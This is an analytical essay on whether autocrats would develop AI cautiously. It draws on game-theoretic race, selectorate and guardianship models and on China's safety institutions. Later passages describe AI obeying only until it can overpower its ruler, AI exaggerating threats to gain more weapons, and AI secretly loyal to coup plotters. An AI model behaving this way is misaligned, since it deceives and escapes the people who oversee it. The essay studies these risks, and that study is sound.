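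If the ruler has a 40 percent chance of being overthrown, she will race whether or not her rival does, because she accepts up to a 52 percent risk of catastrophe even when he holds back. She would break the agreement even if inspectors proved to her that he was keeping it. With these numbers, any chance of overthrow above 12.5 percent would make her cheat, provided she expects success to make her safe.

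A ruler who fears for her life has reason to accept an agreement if she is mainly afraid of AI itself, whoever builds it, but to build AI quickly if she is more afraid of a human enemy whom it could help her defeat. An agreement can protect her from a foreign enemy by stopping his AI project too, but it does not protect her from a coup by her generals. Other governments could make her more willing to comply by promising to help her stay in power, but then they would be protecting a dictator from her own people.

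The dangers of building superintelligence can also restrain an autocrat. If she saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of the AI and, if she kept control, a 15 percent chance that a rival's attack would destroy her, her total risk would be 23.5 percent. A ruler who was safe at home would then refuse the project, though a threatened one would not. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a danger to democracy, but an autocrat may want it. However, she is unlikely to run the system herself, and its managers could use it to depose her. If she trusts nobody with that power, she has a selfish reason not to build the system.

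How carefully a ruler builds AI also depends on how much she fears a rival's victory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

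Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount d. The second team can win only by taking fewer precautions than the leader, by a margin of more than d. That would give it a payoff of at most s − d, where s is the leader's level of precaution. Letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). It will therefore let the leader win only if

s ≤ d/e

So the leader can take precautions of at most d/e, or full precautions if its lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent if e is 1 and 60 percent if e is 0.5. If e is 0.2 or less, there is no danger. A disaster would be equally bad for both teams in every case, but their fear of each other can make it likely.

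A ruler who expects a victorious rival to kill her has an enmity close to 1. Her enmity would be lower if she expected to keep her palace and some of her income under foreign supervision. A ruler's likely fate after defeat therefore affects how safely both sides build AI, and a country that promised to spare defeated rulers might face a less reckless opponent. The opposing ruler would have to believe the promise, which is difficult if that country's AI would leave nobody able to enforce it.

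Armstrong and colleagues also find that additional teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which complicates the case for inspections. A ruler who learns from an inspection that his rival has stopped can more easily hold back, but if he learns that the rival is still working and only slightly behind, he may cut precautions to stay ahead.

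Inspections can also reveal military secrets, which Katzke and Futerman call a common obstacle to arms control. They think the problem would be smaller for superintelligence because building it requires enormous data centres that satellites can see and that are largely separate from a country's ordinary use of AI. That separation is doubtful, since the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public. An autocrat may also worry that foreign inspectors will learn how well her security forces could withstand a coup.

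### How long she expects to rule

Even a ruler with no reason to gamble may not spend much on safety if she expects to lose power or die soon. In the spending model, an autocrat with a surplus of $10 billion a year had $100 billion at stake because she expected to rule indefinitely. The table shows how much she would spend against an immediate danger if she expected to rule for less time, with the same initial risk of 10 percent and the same cost of safety. As before, it leaves out what she would pay to save her own life.

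| Her prospects | Stake | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules indefinitely | $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% |
| Has ten years left | $65 billion | $1.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Faces a 10% chance of overthrow each year | $53 billion | $1.7 billion | 1.9% |
| Has two years left | $19 billion | $0.6 billion | 5.3% |
| Has one year left | $10 billion | $0 | 10% |

Insecurity matters much more if the danger is years away. If the catastrophe would come in 15 years, the ruler who expected to rule indefinitely would have $21 billion at stake in today's terms and would spend $0.7 billion. The ruler with a 10 percent chance of overthrow each year would have $2 billion at stake and would spend nothing. The ruler with ten years left would have nothing at stake.

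New autocrats are usually the least secure. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that small-coalition leaders are the most likely to lose office in their first year, but the most likely to still be in power after ten years. Their estimates imply that, for a leader with the smallest coalition, the yearly risk of removal by domestic opponents falls by about two-thirds between the first and tenth years. Most of this drop is in the risk of regular removal, such as when a regime replaces its leader under its own rules. The risk of a coup or revolution, which an autocrat probably fears most, falls by only about a fifth.

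Established autocrats should still be more willing than new ones to pay for protection from AI, because they can expect more years in power. Olson similarly argues that secure autocrats are more willing to provide public goods in general, because they gain more from a prosperous country. But Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find in *Political Life Cycles* that public goods tend to decline the longer a ruler stays in office.

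They attribute this to how rulers get to know their supporters. A new ruler takes help from anyone who offers it and learns only over time whom she likes and trusts. Her supporters know that she may replace them, so she has to reward them well to keep them loyal. As she removes the people she distrusts, the rest become more confident of keeping their places, which gives them more reason to keep her in power and put down uprisings. This also discourages the public from rebelling. She can then spend less on everyone, and she cuts public goods most because she no longer needs them to prevent a revolt.

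The study covers 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Between a ruler's first and tenth years in power, public goods fall by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one raises them by about four times as much. The evidence for the decline is also fragile. When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with herself over time, public goods still fell, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they measured public goods by spending on health, education and defence. There is stronger evidence that freedom of assembly declines and torture increases.

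The two arguments apply to different kinds of public goods. Once her supporters are loyal, a ruler has less reason to build schools to please people, but her own reasons for preventing an AI catastrophe grow stronger. An established ruler also keeps more of her revenue, so she can afford more protection. If this is right, she could spend less on schools and hospitals each year and more on AI safety, as long as she was young and healthy.

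### Illness and old age

Illness shortens the time she has left and makes her supporters less loyal. They stay with a healthy ruler because they expect her to go on rewarding them. If she dies, her successor may drop them, just as a successful rebel would. Let h be the chance that she survives until the next round. In the model that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use, a supporter who stays loyal keeps his place with probability

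h + (1 − h)W/S

Suppose a ruler has a coalition of 1,000 drawn from a selectorate of a million. A supporter is almost certain of a lasting place in her coalition if she is healthy, but his chance falls to about 50 percent if she has an even chance of dying. His chance of a lasting place under a rival is one in a thousand either way. Loyalty to an ill ruler is therefore worth only half as much to him, and she has to pay him more to keep it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 as chronically ill rulers whose supporters may have let popular uprisings succeed.

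They tested the theory by finding out what leaders eventually died of. In the year a leader would die of a chronic illness such as cancer, the risk that domestic opponents would remove her was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. If the cause was not a known chronic illness, and supporters were less likely to have expected the death, the risk was about 2.5 times that of a healthy leader. Being ten years older raised the risk of a coup or revolution by about 60 percent.

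The results are less clear about whether illness is especially dangerous for autocrats. Illness multiplied the risk of removal by a similar amount whatever the size of the coalition. Autocrats start with a much higher risk of violent removal, so the same multiple adds more danger for them. But the effect of chronic illness on coups and revolutions fell just short of statistical significance. The data may understate this effect, because the study assumed that leaders who died violently had been healthy.

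A dying autocrat therefore has several reasons to neglect a danger from AI. She has few years to lose, and her supporters take more of the money she could have spent on safety. She may also need AI to save her from a coup. If an AI project might cure her, she has even more reason to gamble. Rulers keep serious illnesses secret to stop their supporters from deserting, so a country that signed an agreement with her while she was cautious might not learn for years that she had become desperate.

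Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the year when a leader died of a chronic illness. They attribute this to larger rewards for supporters and to political reforms. If supporters feared an AI catastrophe, a sick ruler would have more reason than a healthy one to listen to them.

### Heirs

A ruler who wants her children to inherit her power can care about events long after her death. Olson argues that dynastic succession benefits a king's subjects for this reason. The ruler with ten years left had nothing at stake in a catastrophe 15 years away. If she valued her heir's rule as much as her own, and expected it to be secure, she would have $21 billion at stake and spend $0.7 billion on safety. If she valued it half as much, her stake would be just above $10 billion, the level at which she would start spending on safety.

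Love of family can have the same effect even when a ruler's children won't inherit power. Bostrom notes that old people who would personally benefit from an early launch of superintelligence might prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren. He thinks this roughly cancels out across the whole population, because younger people also love parents and grandparents who may not live to see a later launch. It is less likely to cancel out for a single old ruler, because most of the people she loves are probably younger than she is.

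An heir could also help a sick ruler keep her supporters, if they expected the heir to retain them. In the example of a ruler with an even chance of dying, a loyal supporter who thought the heir was 80 percent likely to retain him would put his chance of keeping his place at 90 percent instead of 50. But supporters have reason to doubt that an heir would retain them. Melnick and colleagues point out that Kim Jong Un removed his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, who had been instrumental in bringing him to power, about a year after consolidating power in North Korea. An heir may also be unwilling to wait for power, which gives an insecure ruler a reason not to name one. Heirs are therefore most likely to make a ruler more careful where the succession is already settled.

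### The hope of a much longer life

Old age would shorten a ruler's time horizon much less if AI could cure it. Humanity will probably survive the next 30 years without superintelligence, but a 75-year-old ruler almost certainly will not, so launching superintelligence despite the risks is more attractive to her than to someone concerned with humanity as a whole. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

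In Bostrom's simple model, superintelligence raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. The table extends his calculation to people closer to death. It shows the largest risk of immediate death they should accept if they must choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A 3 percent discount rate gives each year about 3 percent less weight than the one before.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 10% discount rate |
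|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97% | 44% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 76% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 87% | 66% |

Age makes the most difference for impatient people. At a 10 percent discount rate, a ruler with ten years left should accept more than twice as much risk as an average person should.

Old people also have less time to wait for safer AI. Suppose superintelligence now carries a 30 percent risk. Without discounting, someone with a one in 40 chance of dying each year should wait another year if research would cut the risk below about 28 percent. For a ruler with a one in ten chance of dying each year, the risk would have to fall below about 22 percent.

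These calculations probably exaggerate how reckless old rulers would be. Apart from discounting, they treat a year of life after the first thousand as equal to any other. Bostrom doubts that many people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lives and dying at once. He also expects people who are satisfied and secure to prefer a later launch than people who are poor or miserable. An old autocrat may be close to death, but she lives very well, which may make her more willing to wait.

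The threat of overthrow also reduces the value of medical progress. If a ruler with ten years left also had a 5 percent chance each year of dying in a coup, a cure for ageing would give her about 20 more years on average, not 1,400. If she doesn't discount future years, she should then accept a risk of AI catastrophe of about 66 percent instead of 99.3 percent. The higher figure applies only if AI can protect her from her enemies as well as from ageing.

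Older people do not always want AI developers to hurry. Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent under present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*.

At least two autocrats have shown an interest in living longer. On 3 September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up a conversation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025), Xi said that some people born this century might live to 150. Putin, who was 72, said that medicine and technology could let people feel younger and even become immortal. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) reports that he was thinking of repeated organ transplants, but describes these as unlikely to work because ageing affects the entire body.

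The exchange is weak evidence of whether either man would gamble on AI. Troianovski and Buckley, in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, describe it as small talk, and the reported remarks concern medicine, not superintelligence. If the two men expect medicine to keep them alive, they have less reason to rush AI development. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They would then be less likely to die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than they are now during a ten-year wait.

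## Whether warnings reach the ruler and supporters can restrain her

All of these calculations use the risk as the ruler perceives it, because a threat changes her behaviour only if she believes it. Few rulers can judge for themselves whether an AI system is dangerous, so they depend on what other people tell them.

The autocrat with $100 billion at stake spends $2.3 billion to cut a 10 percent risk to 1 percent. If she thought the initial risk was only 3 percent when it was really 10, she would spend $1.1 billion, and the true risk would still be above 3 percent. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so she cannot check the estimate against experience, and anyone who wants to keep building AI can tell her it is exaggerated.

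### Why insecure rulers get worse advice

In "Dictators and Their Viziers", the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a rational ruler might choose poor advisers. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes their model as the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. The vizier, or chief minister, has to judge how dangerous the ruler's enemies are, and the better he is at this, the better he can judge when he would gain by joining them.

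In the model, the ruler appoints a vizier, knowing how competent he is. A plotter, who may be strong or weak, then offers the vizier a reward for his help. The vizier judges the plotter's strength, and is right more often if he is competent. He joins the plot if the reward, weighted by the plot's chance of success, is worth more to him than his present post. If he joins and the plot fails, the ruler punishes him.

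Some invented numbers illustrate the result. Suppose three plotters in ten are strong. A strong plotter succeeds if the vizier helps, and every other plot fails. The vizier's post is worth 1 to him, the plotter offers him 2, and the ruler executes him if he joins a plot that fails. If the vizier cannot tell strong plotters from weak ones, he expects 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from joining, so he stays loyal. If he can always tell, he joins every strong plotter.

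Between these extremes, let a be the probability that the vizier judges a plotter correctly. If he thinks the plotter is strong, he joins when

2 × 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7(1 − a)) > 1

The fraction is the chance that the plotter is strong. The condition holds whenever the vizier's accuracy, a, is above 70 percent, so a ruler who wants above all to keep her office will avoid anyone more accurate than that. She can trust a more accurate vizier if she makes his post more valuable. If she raised its value to 1.5, she could trust one who was right up to 87.5 percent of the time.

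Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable rulers sacrifice the most competence in their viziers. If half of all plotters were strong, the ruler in the example could trust only a vizier whose judgement was no better than a coin toss. Rulers who fear overthrow already have reason to gamble on AI, and they are also likely to get the worst advice about the odds.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) offers another model, in which a subordinate chooses how loyal to be and also has a task such as carrying out economic policy. His loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. Competent people can expect to do well elsewhere if the ruler falls, so they have less reason to protect her than a mediocre official, who owes his position to her and may never find another as good.

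A warning that reaches the ruler can still be useless if the adviser who gives it is often wrong. Suppose one AI project in ten would cause a catastrophe, and she would accept a risk of up to 20 percent. If an adviser who is right 95 percent of the time warns her about a project, she should put the risk at 68 percent and stop. If he is right 70 percent of the time, his warning raises her estimate only to 21 percent, barely enough to stop her. If he is right 65 percent of the time, her estimate rises only to 17 percent, and she goes ahead.

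These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists calls their work a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

A struggle for power can leave a ruler badly informed, as it did in Egypt before the Six-Day War of 1967. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace*, discusses the case. President Gamal Abdel Nasser was competing with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who controlled the intelligence agencies. The agencies were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they learned little about the Israeli military. Army leaders also deceived Nasser about their forces' readiness, and Egypt lost disastrously.

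Other rulers weaken their armies to prevent coups. They purge able officers, create rival forces, forbid neighbouring units to communicate and allow little realistic training. A ruler who managed AI laboratories this way would stop researchers from comparing notes about dangerous behaviour in their systems.

### Fear, silence and the hope that AI will see through it

Even an able and honest adviser needs accurate information from subordinates. The more people fear a ruler's power to punish, the less willing they are to show her what they think, so she cannot tell whose support is sincere. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the "dictator's dilemma". The same fear can keep an engineer from reporting that a project the ruler favours is going wrong.

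Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a Journal of Democracy article on the surveillance of dissent, argue that AI will not solve this problem by finding patterns that frightened officials keep from a ruler. People who fear the state censor themselves, use coded language and move conversations into private channels, so the AI is trained on what they let the state see. Officials distort the data further by under-reporting trouble when their superiors want stability and exaggerating it when their superiors want vigilance. The ruler then receives the same bad information as precise-looking scores, and may trust it more.

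China's health codes, which used colours to control movement during the COVID-19 pandemic, are an example of such distortion. A red code was supposed to mark someone as an infection risk, but in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly gave red codes to aggrieved bank depositors to stop them from travelling to a protest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that even accurate systems produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. If one person in 10,000 is a real threat and the system is right 99 percent of the time, only about one in 100 people it flags will be a threat. The state can raise the threshold for an alarm, but it will miss more real threats. A government looking for signs of an AI catastrophe would face the same choice, and after a long series of false alarms it might ignore a real one.

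The problem is probably less severe for AI risk than for dissent. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that scientists can repeat, and foreign researchers publish results that the ruler's officials cannot alter. But the most important evidence may come from inside her laboratories. A director who will lose his funding if he misses a deadline has reason to describe an AI's attempt to evade its controls as a minor software fault. An AI adviser trained on such reports would understate how often serious incidents happen.

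### Why experts may be free to warn about AI

A warning about AI is often safer to deliver than other bad news because it does not have to criticise the ruler. An official who reports famine may be telling her that her farm policy has failed, whereas a scientist who says that future AI could escape human control is describing a technical problem that every country faces.

The loyalty trade-off may also be weaker for AI experts. Egorov and Sonin's vizier is dangerous because he understands plots, but knowing how neural networks fail does not help a computer scientist judge which general is about to rebel. The ruler can therefore employ the best scientist available and keep him away from the army. This becomes harder once AI runs her surveillance or weapons, because the people who understand those systems best could use them against her.

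China is the best-documented case of such warnings travelling upward. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They trace concern about catastrophic risks to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and describe several influential people who took it up:

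- Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".
- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that in 2021 called for AI to remain under human control at all times.
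- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019.
- Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national committee on AI governance and has warned the United Nations Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

Foreign contacts helped make their concern respectable. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics joined foreign scientists in signing a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, China attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety. Some of the Chinese experts wanted one too, and several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In July, a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating a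 system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute.

The outcome was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing universities and research centres, built around Tsinghua University in Beijing. A document presented at the launch called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Scientists and former officials who had worried in private had thus formed an organisation with government support, in a country that tightly restricts political criticism.

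CnAISDA's power at home was much less impressive. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test AI models itself, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

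Singer and colleagues think that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in international discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth. The warnings had clearly reached high levels, and Chinese leaders have since spoken of serious AI risks themselves, but this does not show that they feared for their lives. A ruler who wanted only to take part in international discussions would also have had reason to support CnAISDA.

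Experts are also freer to give general warnings than specific ones. DeepSeek's chief executive met Xi and Premier Li Qiang soon after the Chinese company released a highly capable model in January 2025. Anyone who reported a dangerous fault in that model would have been criticising a national success that the leadership had embraced. DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies have signed safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by a government ministry. Those commitments protect people only if employees can report failures that would delay a product or embarrass its official backers.

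### What supporters would risk to stop the ruler

If the ruler hears a warning and ignores it, her supporters might still stop her. They would die in the same catastrophe, and they may be younger or have less to gain from the project. But they could lose their positions by opposing her. The loyalty norm makes this a serious loss, because a new ruler would probably exclude them.

Suppose a project has a chance p of killing everyone, and a challenger promises to cancel it. A place in the winning coalition is worth 1 to a supporter, life outside it is worth x, and death is worth 0. If he backs the challenger, his chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W/S. Leaving aside the immediate rewards from either side, he does better to defect if

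W/S + (1 − W/S)x > 1 − p

which is the same as

p > (1 − W/S)(1 − x)

The table shows the largest risk of death he would tolerate before defecting.

| Value of life outside the coalition (x) | Coalition is a thousandth of the selectorate | Coalition is half of the selectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

If W/S is tiny, a general who would lose half of what he values by leaving the coalition would tolerate almost an even chance of death. The loyalty norm lets the ruler keep a large surplus, which gives her more reason to fear a catastrophe, but it also makes her supporters less likely to restrain her if she does not fear one.

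Supporters should be much less tolerant of a project that would allow AI to replace them. They would lose their positions if it succeeded and their lives if it failed, so they would be better off under any challenger who cancelled it. But they would have to recognise the danger before AI took over their work, because afterwards the ruler would no longer need their support.

The table also leaves out the chance that the challenger loses or that the ruler punishes the supporter first. Each supporter would prefer that somebody else take those risks. Suppose a project has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and one supporter's opposition would make the project one percentage point more likely to be cancelled. Speaking up lowers his chance of dying in a catastrophe by only 0.2 percentage points. If the ruler kills one in 20 critics, speaking up is far more dangerous for him than staying silent,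 even though the supporters together could remove the whole 20 percent risk.

Smaller coalitions can have an advantage in restraining the ruler. In a group of ten, one member's opposition might make cancellation ten percentage points more likely and so lower his risk by two points, which is still less than the five-point risk of punishment. But ten people can meet, and if they sit on a committee with the authority to vote against the ruler, none of them has to oppose her alone.

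Rulers know this and may weaken any group that could act together. Smith (2022) uses selectorate theory to argue that a ruler who mainly fears a mass uprising enlarges her coalition, while one who mainly fears a coup shrinks it. A ruler who fears that her supporters will turn against her over AI may therefore remove those most able to organise the others.

### Dictators whose supporters can punish them

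Weeks's research on war provides the best evidence that some autocratic elites can restrain a ruler. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her later book, she divides autocracies by whether elites can punish the ruler and whether those in charge are civilians or soldiers. Personalist rulers, whom no group of insiders can reliably hold to account, are "bosses" if they are civilians and "strongmen" if they come from the military. A "machine" is a civilian regime with powerful elites, such as a ruling party's leadership, and a "junta" is its military equivalent.

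She compared how often these regimes threatened or used force against other countries, how their wars ended and what happened to leaders who lost. The table gives the book's findings as Reiter and colleagues summarise them.

| Regime | Who can remove the ruler | Starting conflicts | Results in war | After a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elites | No more often than democracies | As likely to win as democracies | Ruler often loses office |
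| Junta | Military officers | More often than democracies and machines | No significant difference from either | Ruler loses office about as often as in either |
| Boss | No reliable group | More often than democracies and machines | More likely to lose | Ruler more likely to survive |
| Strongman | No reliable group | Most often | More likely to lose | Ruler more likely to survive |

Weeks explains the pattern partly by fear of punishment. The leader of a machine avoids wars she might lose because her colleagues would remove her for losing. Personalist rulers have less to fear from failure, and Weeks argues that people who become personalist rulers also tend to be more willing to use force. Civilian elites are generally more sceptical of force than officers, which would explain why juntas start more conflicts than machines. Juntas are the rarest of the four types and account for about 14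 percent of years of authoritarian rule between 1946 and 1999.

The statistical evidence is open to several objections. Hein Goemans, one of the reviewers in Reiter and colleagues, argues that counting every pair of countries in every year makes the results look more certain than they are. Regime type usually stays the same from year to year, so it cannot by itself explain why a country goes to war in one year and not another. Alex Weisiger suggests that Communist ideology or some other factor might account for some of the results. Juntas may look more aggressive than they are because officers tend to take power in countries with hostile neighbours.

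The findings also apply imperfectly to AI. Supporters can punish a ruler for losing a war, but nobody would be left to punish her for human extinction, and punishing her after an AI takeover would make no difference. To prevent a catastrophe, supporters would have to veto a dangerous project beforehand or punish the ruler for smaller accidents.

Colleagues could restrain the ruler by punishing her for smaller accidents. Suppose a project has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of an accident that ends the project without killing anyone. Success would make the ruler's life and rule 25 percent more valuable to her. If the accident would leave her position unchanged, she will go ahead, because the project is worth 0.75 × 1.25 + 0.10 = 1.04 times what she has now. If her colleagues would depose her for the accident and she would then lose everything, the project is worth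 only 0.94 times what she has now, and she will refuse. The threat of being deposed would give her more reason to hide accidents, so her colleagues would need their own sources of information.

Elites can restrain a ruler only if they are more cautious than she is. Alexander Downes points out in Reiter and colleagues that many civilian rulers answer to soldiers who may want them to be more aggressive. In 1931, Japan's army in Manchuria provoked a war against the prime minister's orders. The army could also bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister, so opposing a war could be more dangerous for a Japanese politician than starting one. Such arrangements may be common, since military actors overthrew 260 of the 501 leaders who lost office by irregular means and whose manner of removal is known. If generals wanted AI weapons quickly, a civilian ruler who depended on them might take risks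 with AI that she would otherwise refuse.

Goemans adds that the threat of punishment can push a ruler to "gamble for resurrection", taking a large risk in the hope of staying in power. The threat makes her careful only if keeping her office depends on avoiding the disaster, as when a ruling committee would remove her only for a blunder. If the committee is already planning to replace her, she has more reason to gamble.

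The argument for self-interested caution therefore fits best in autocracies where a civilian ruler governs through a party leadership that meets regularly, controls the army and can remove her for recklessness. It also helps if she is otherwise secure enough to tolerate competent advisers and has years in office to protect. In a personalist regime, much more depends on what the ruler believes. She can stop a project faster than any committee if she is secure, well informed and frightened, but her supporters probably cannot correct her if she is mistaken.

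Weeks generally classifies China after 1976 as a machine, which would put it among the autocracies most likely to be careful. But in 2018 China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi later began a third term. If power now rests more with Xi than with his colleagues, the party leadership is a weaker safeguard than Weeks's classification implies, and more depends on whether experts such as Yao and Xue can persuade him.

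## When protection against rivals raises the risk from AI

A ruler whose scientists convince her that AI is dangerous still has to worry about rivals. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. No ruler has ever lost office to an AI. Such a ruler may therefore care more about protection from her generals than from AI, and if she uses AI to protect herself from them, she may make everyone less safe. The argument that a selfish ruler will be careful with AI assumes instead that the protection she seeks for herself also protects others.

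### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs armed guards against rebels and foreign enemies, but guards strong enough to protect her could also depose her. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Muammar Qaddafi, who took power in Libya through a coup, deliberately kept his army weak. This made another coup less likely but left him less protected against rebels and foreign enemies.

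McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a general who seizes power must also face the ruler's enemies. After soldiers overthrew Mali's government in March 2012, they still faced a rebellion by Tuareg fighters.

In their model, a general chooses between loyalty and a coup, and whoever wins must then face an outside threat. Let b be what the general's present position is worth to him, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1 and death or prison is worth 0. Let A be the chance that his coup would succeed, B the chance that his army would defeat the outside threat, and c the cost to him of attempting a coup. He stays loyal if

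bB ≥ AB − c

Suppose his position is worth 0.25, and a coup would cost him 0.3 and succeed 80 percent of the time. If his army has a 90 percent chance of defeating the outside threat, loyalty is worth 0.23 and a coup 0.42, so he rebels. If it has a 50 percent chance, loyalty is worth 0.13 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. A ruler facing a serious threat can therefore strengthen her army without provoking a coup. Saddam Hussein relaxed his controls on the Iraqi military during the war with Iran, when the state's survival was at stake.

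When the threat is milder, the ruler can keep the general loyal by giving him fewer troops and weapons. She can also choose him from a group that does well under her rule. In the model, nobody attempts a coup as long as she knows how serious the threat is, although her army may be weaker than she would like.

The dilemma returns if the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If she overestimates it, she gives him a strong army, and he can safely turn it against her because he knows the enemy is weak. If she underestimates it, he stays loyal but may lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev argue that such disagreements are most likely in peacetime, and point to two studies that found fewer coups during wars and crises. But this may be because armies at war have less opportunity to plot. A dangerous neighbour also does not guarantee loyalty. Syria had at least eight successful coups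 between 1950 and 1970, while its conflict with Israel continued.

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also betray a ruler without attacking her, by refusing to fight a popular uprising or rebellion and so letting it succeed. He argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler.

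### Guards that need no pay

AI guards could solve these problems if they reliably do what the ruler wants. They need no wages and have no relatives among the protesters, and she would no longer have to worry about a general's ambitions. But they may be misaligned or secretly loyal to someone else, and the ruler may then have less influence over them than she had over the general.

*Algorithmic A-Legality*, which doubts that punishment can deter AI agents, adds that they lack the sense of honour and devotion to a cause that keep some people loyal, and can only simulate these. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a guard that a failed coup could not hurt would have a c of zero. B then cancels out, and the guard stays loyal only if

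b ≥ A

The outside threat, however severe, no longer affects whether such a guard turns on the ruler, because it reduces the value of loyalty and of a coup by the same proportion.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* probably goes too far, because an AI that pursues a goal has reason to obey if disobedience could get it switched off before it achieves that goal. But that reason would disappear once the AI was strong enough to defeat the ruler. She could therefore learn little from years of good service about what her AI guards would do when they no longer had to obey.

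The ruler is also likely to know less about her enemies than her AI does. If a misaligned system read intercepted messages, estimated her enemies' strength and commanded her weapons, it could exaggerate the threat so that she gave it more weapons, much as a disloyal general could. She would be safer getting her estimates from somebody with no connection to the system.

McMahon and Slantchev disagree with Egorov and Sonin, who expect vulnerable rulers to choose less competent advisers. They think a ruler should always appoint the most competent general she can find and limit his resources instead, because weapons cost money and competence does not. The equivalent for AI would be to use the most capable system but restrict what it controls. This is harder with AI, because a capable system might hack into weapons that the ruler had kept from it, whereas a clever general cannot create extra battalions.

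### How people could seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research institute Forethought, examines how a few people could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three main dangers.

One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines designed to put the head of state's orders above everything else would obey. These machines would not have to replace the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other units stayed out of the way. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson says a plotter might need the loyalty of only a tenth of the military's AI systems if the rest were designed to do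 nothing in a constitutional crisis.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the government while working for a company head, an official or a foreign state. Forethought is most worried about the leaders of AI projects, who could order one generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next long before any army bought those systems.

The third danger is exclusive access. If a few people controlled AI much better than anyone else's, they could use it to plan a coup, break into military systems or design weapons in secret.

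An autocrat would want AI that is openly loyal to her and exclusive access to it, but her subordinates might use exclusive access of their own, or AI that is secretly loyal to them, to depose her. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government puts all advanced AI development under one director, who makes the systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with the army's robots.

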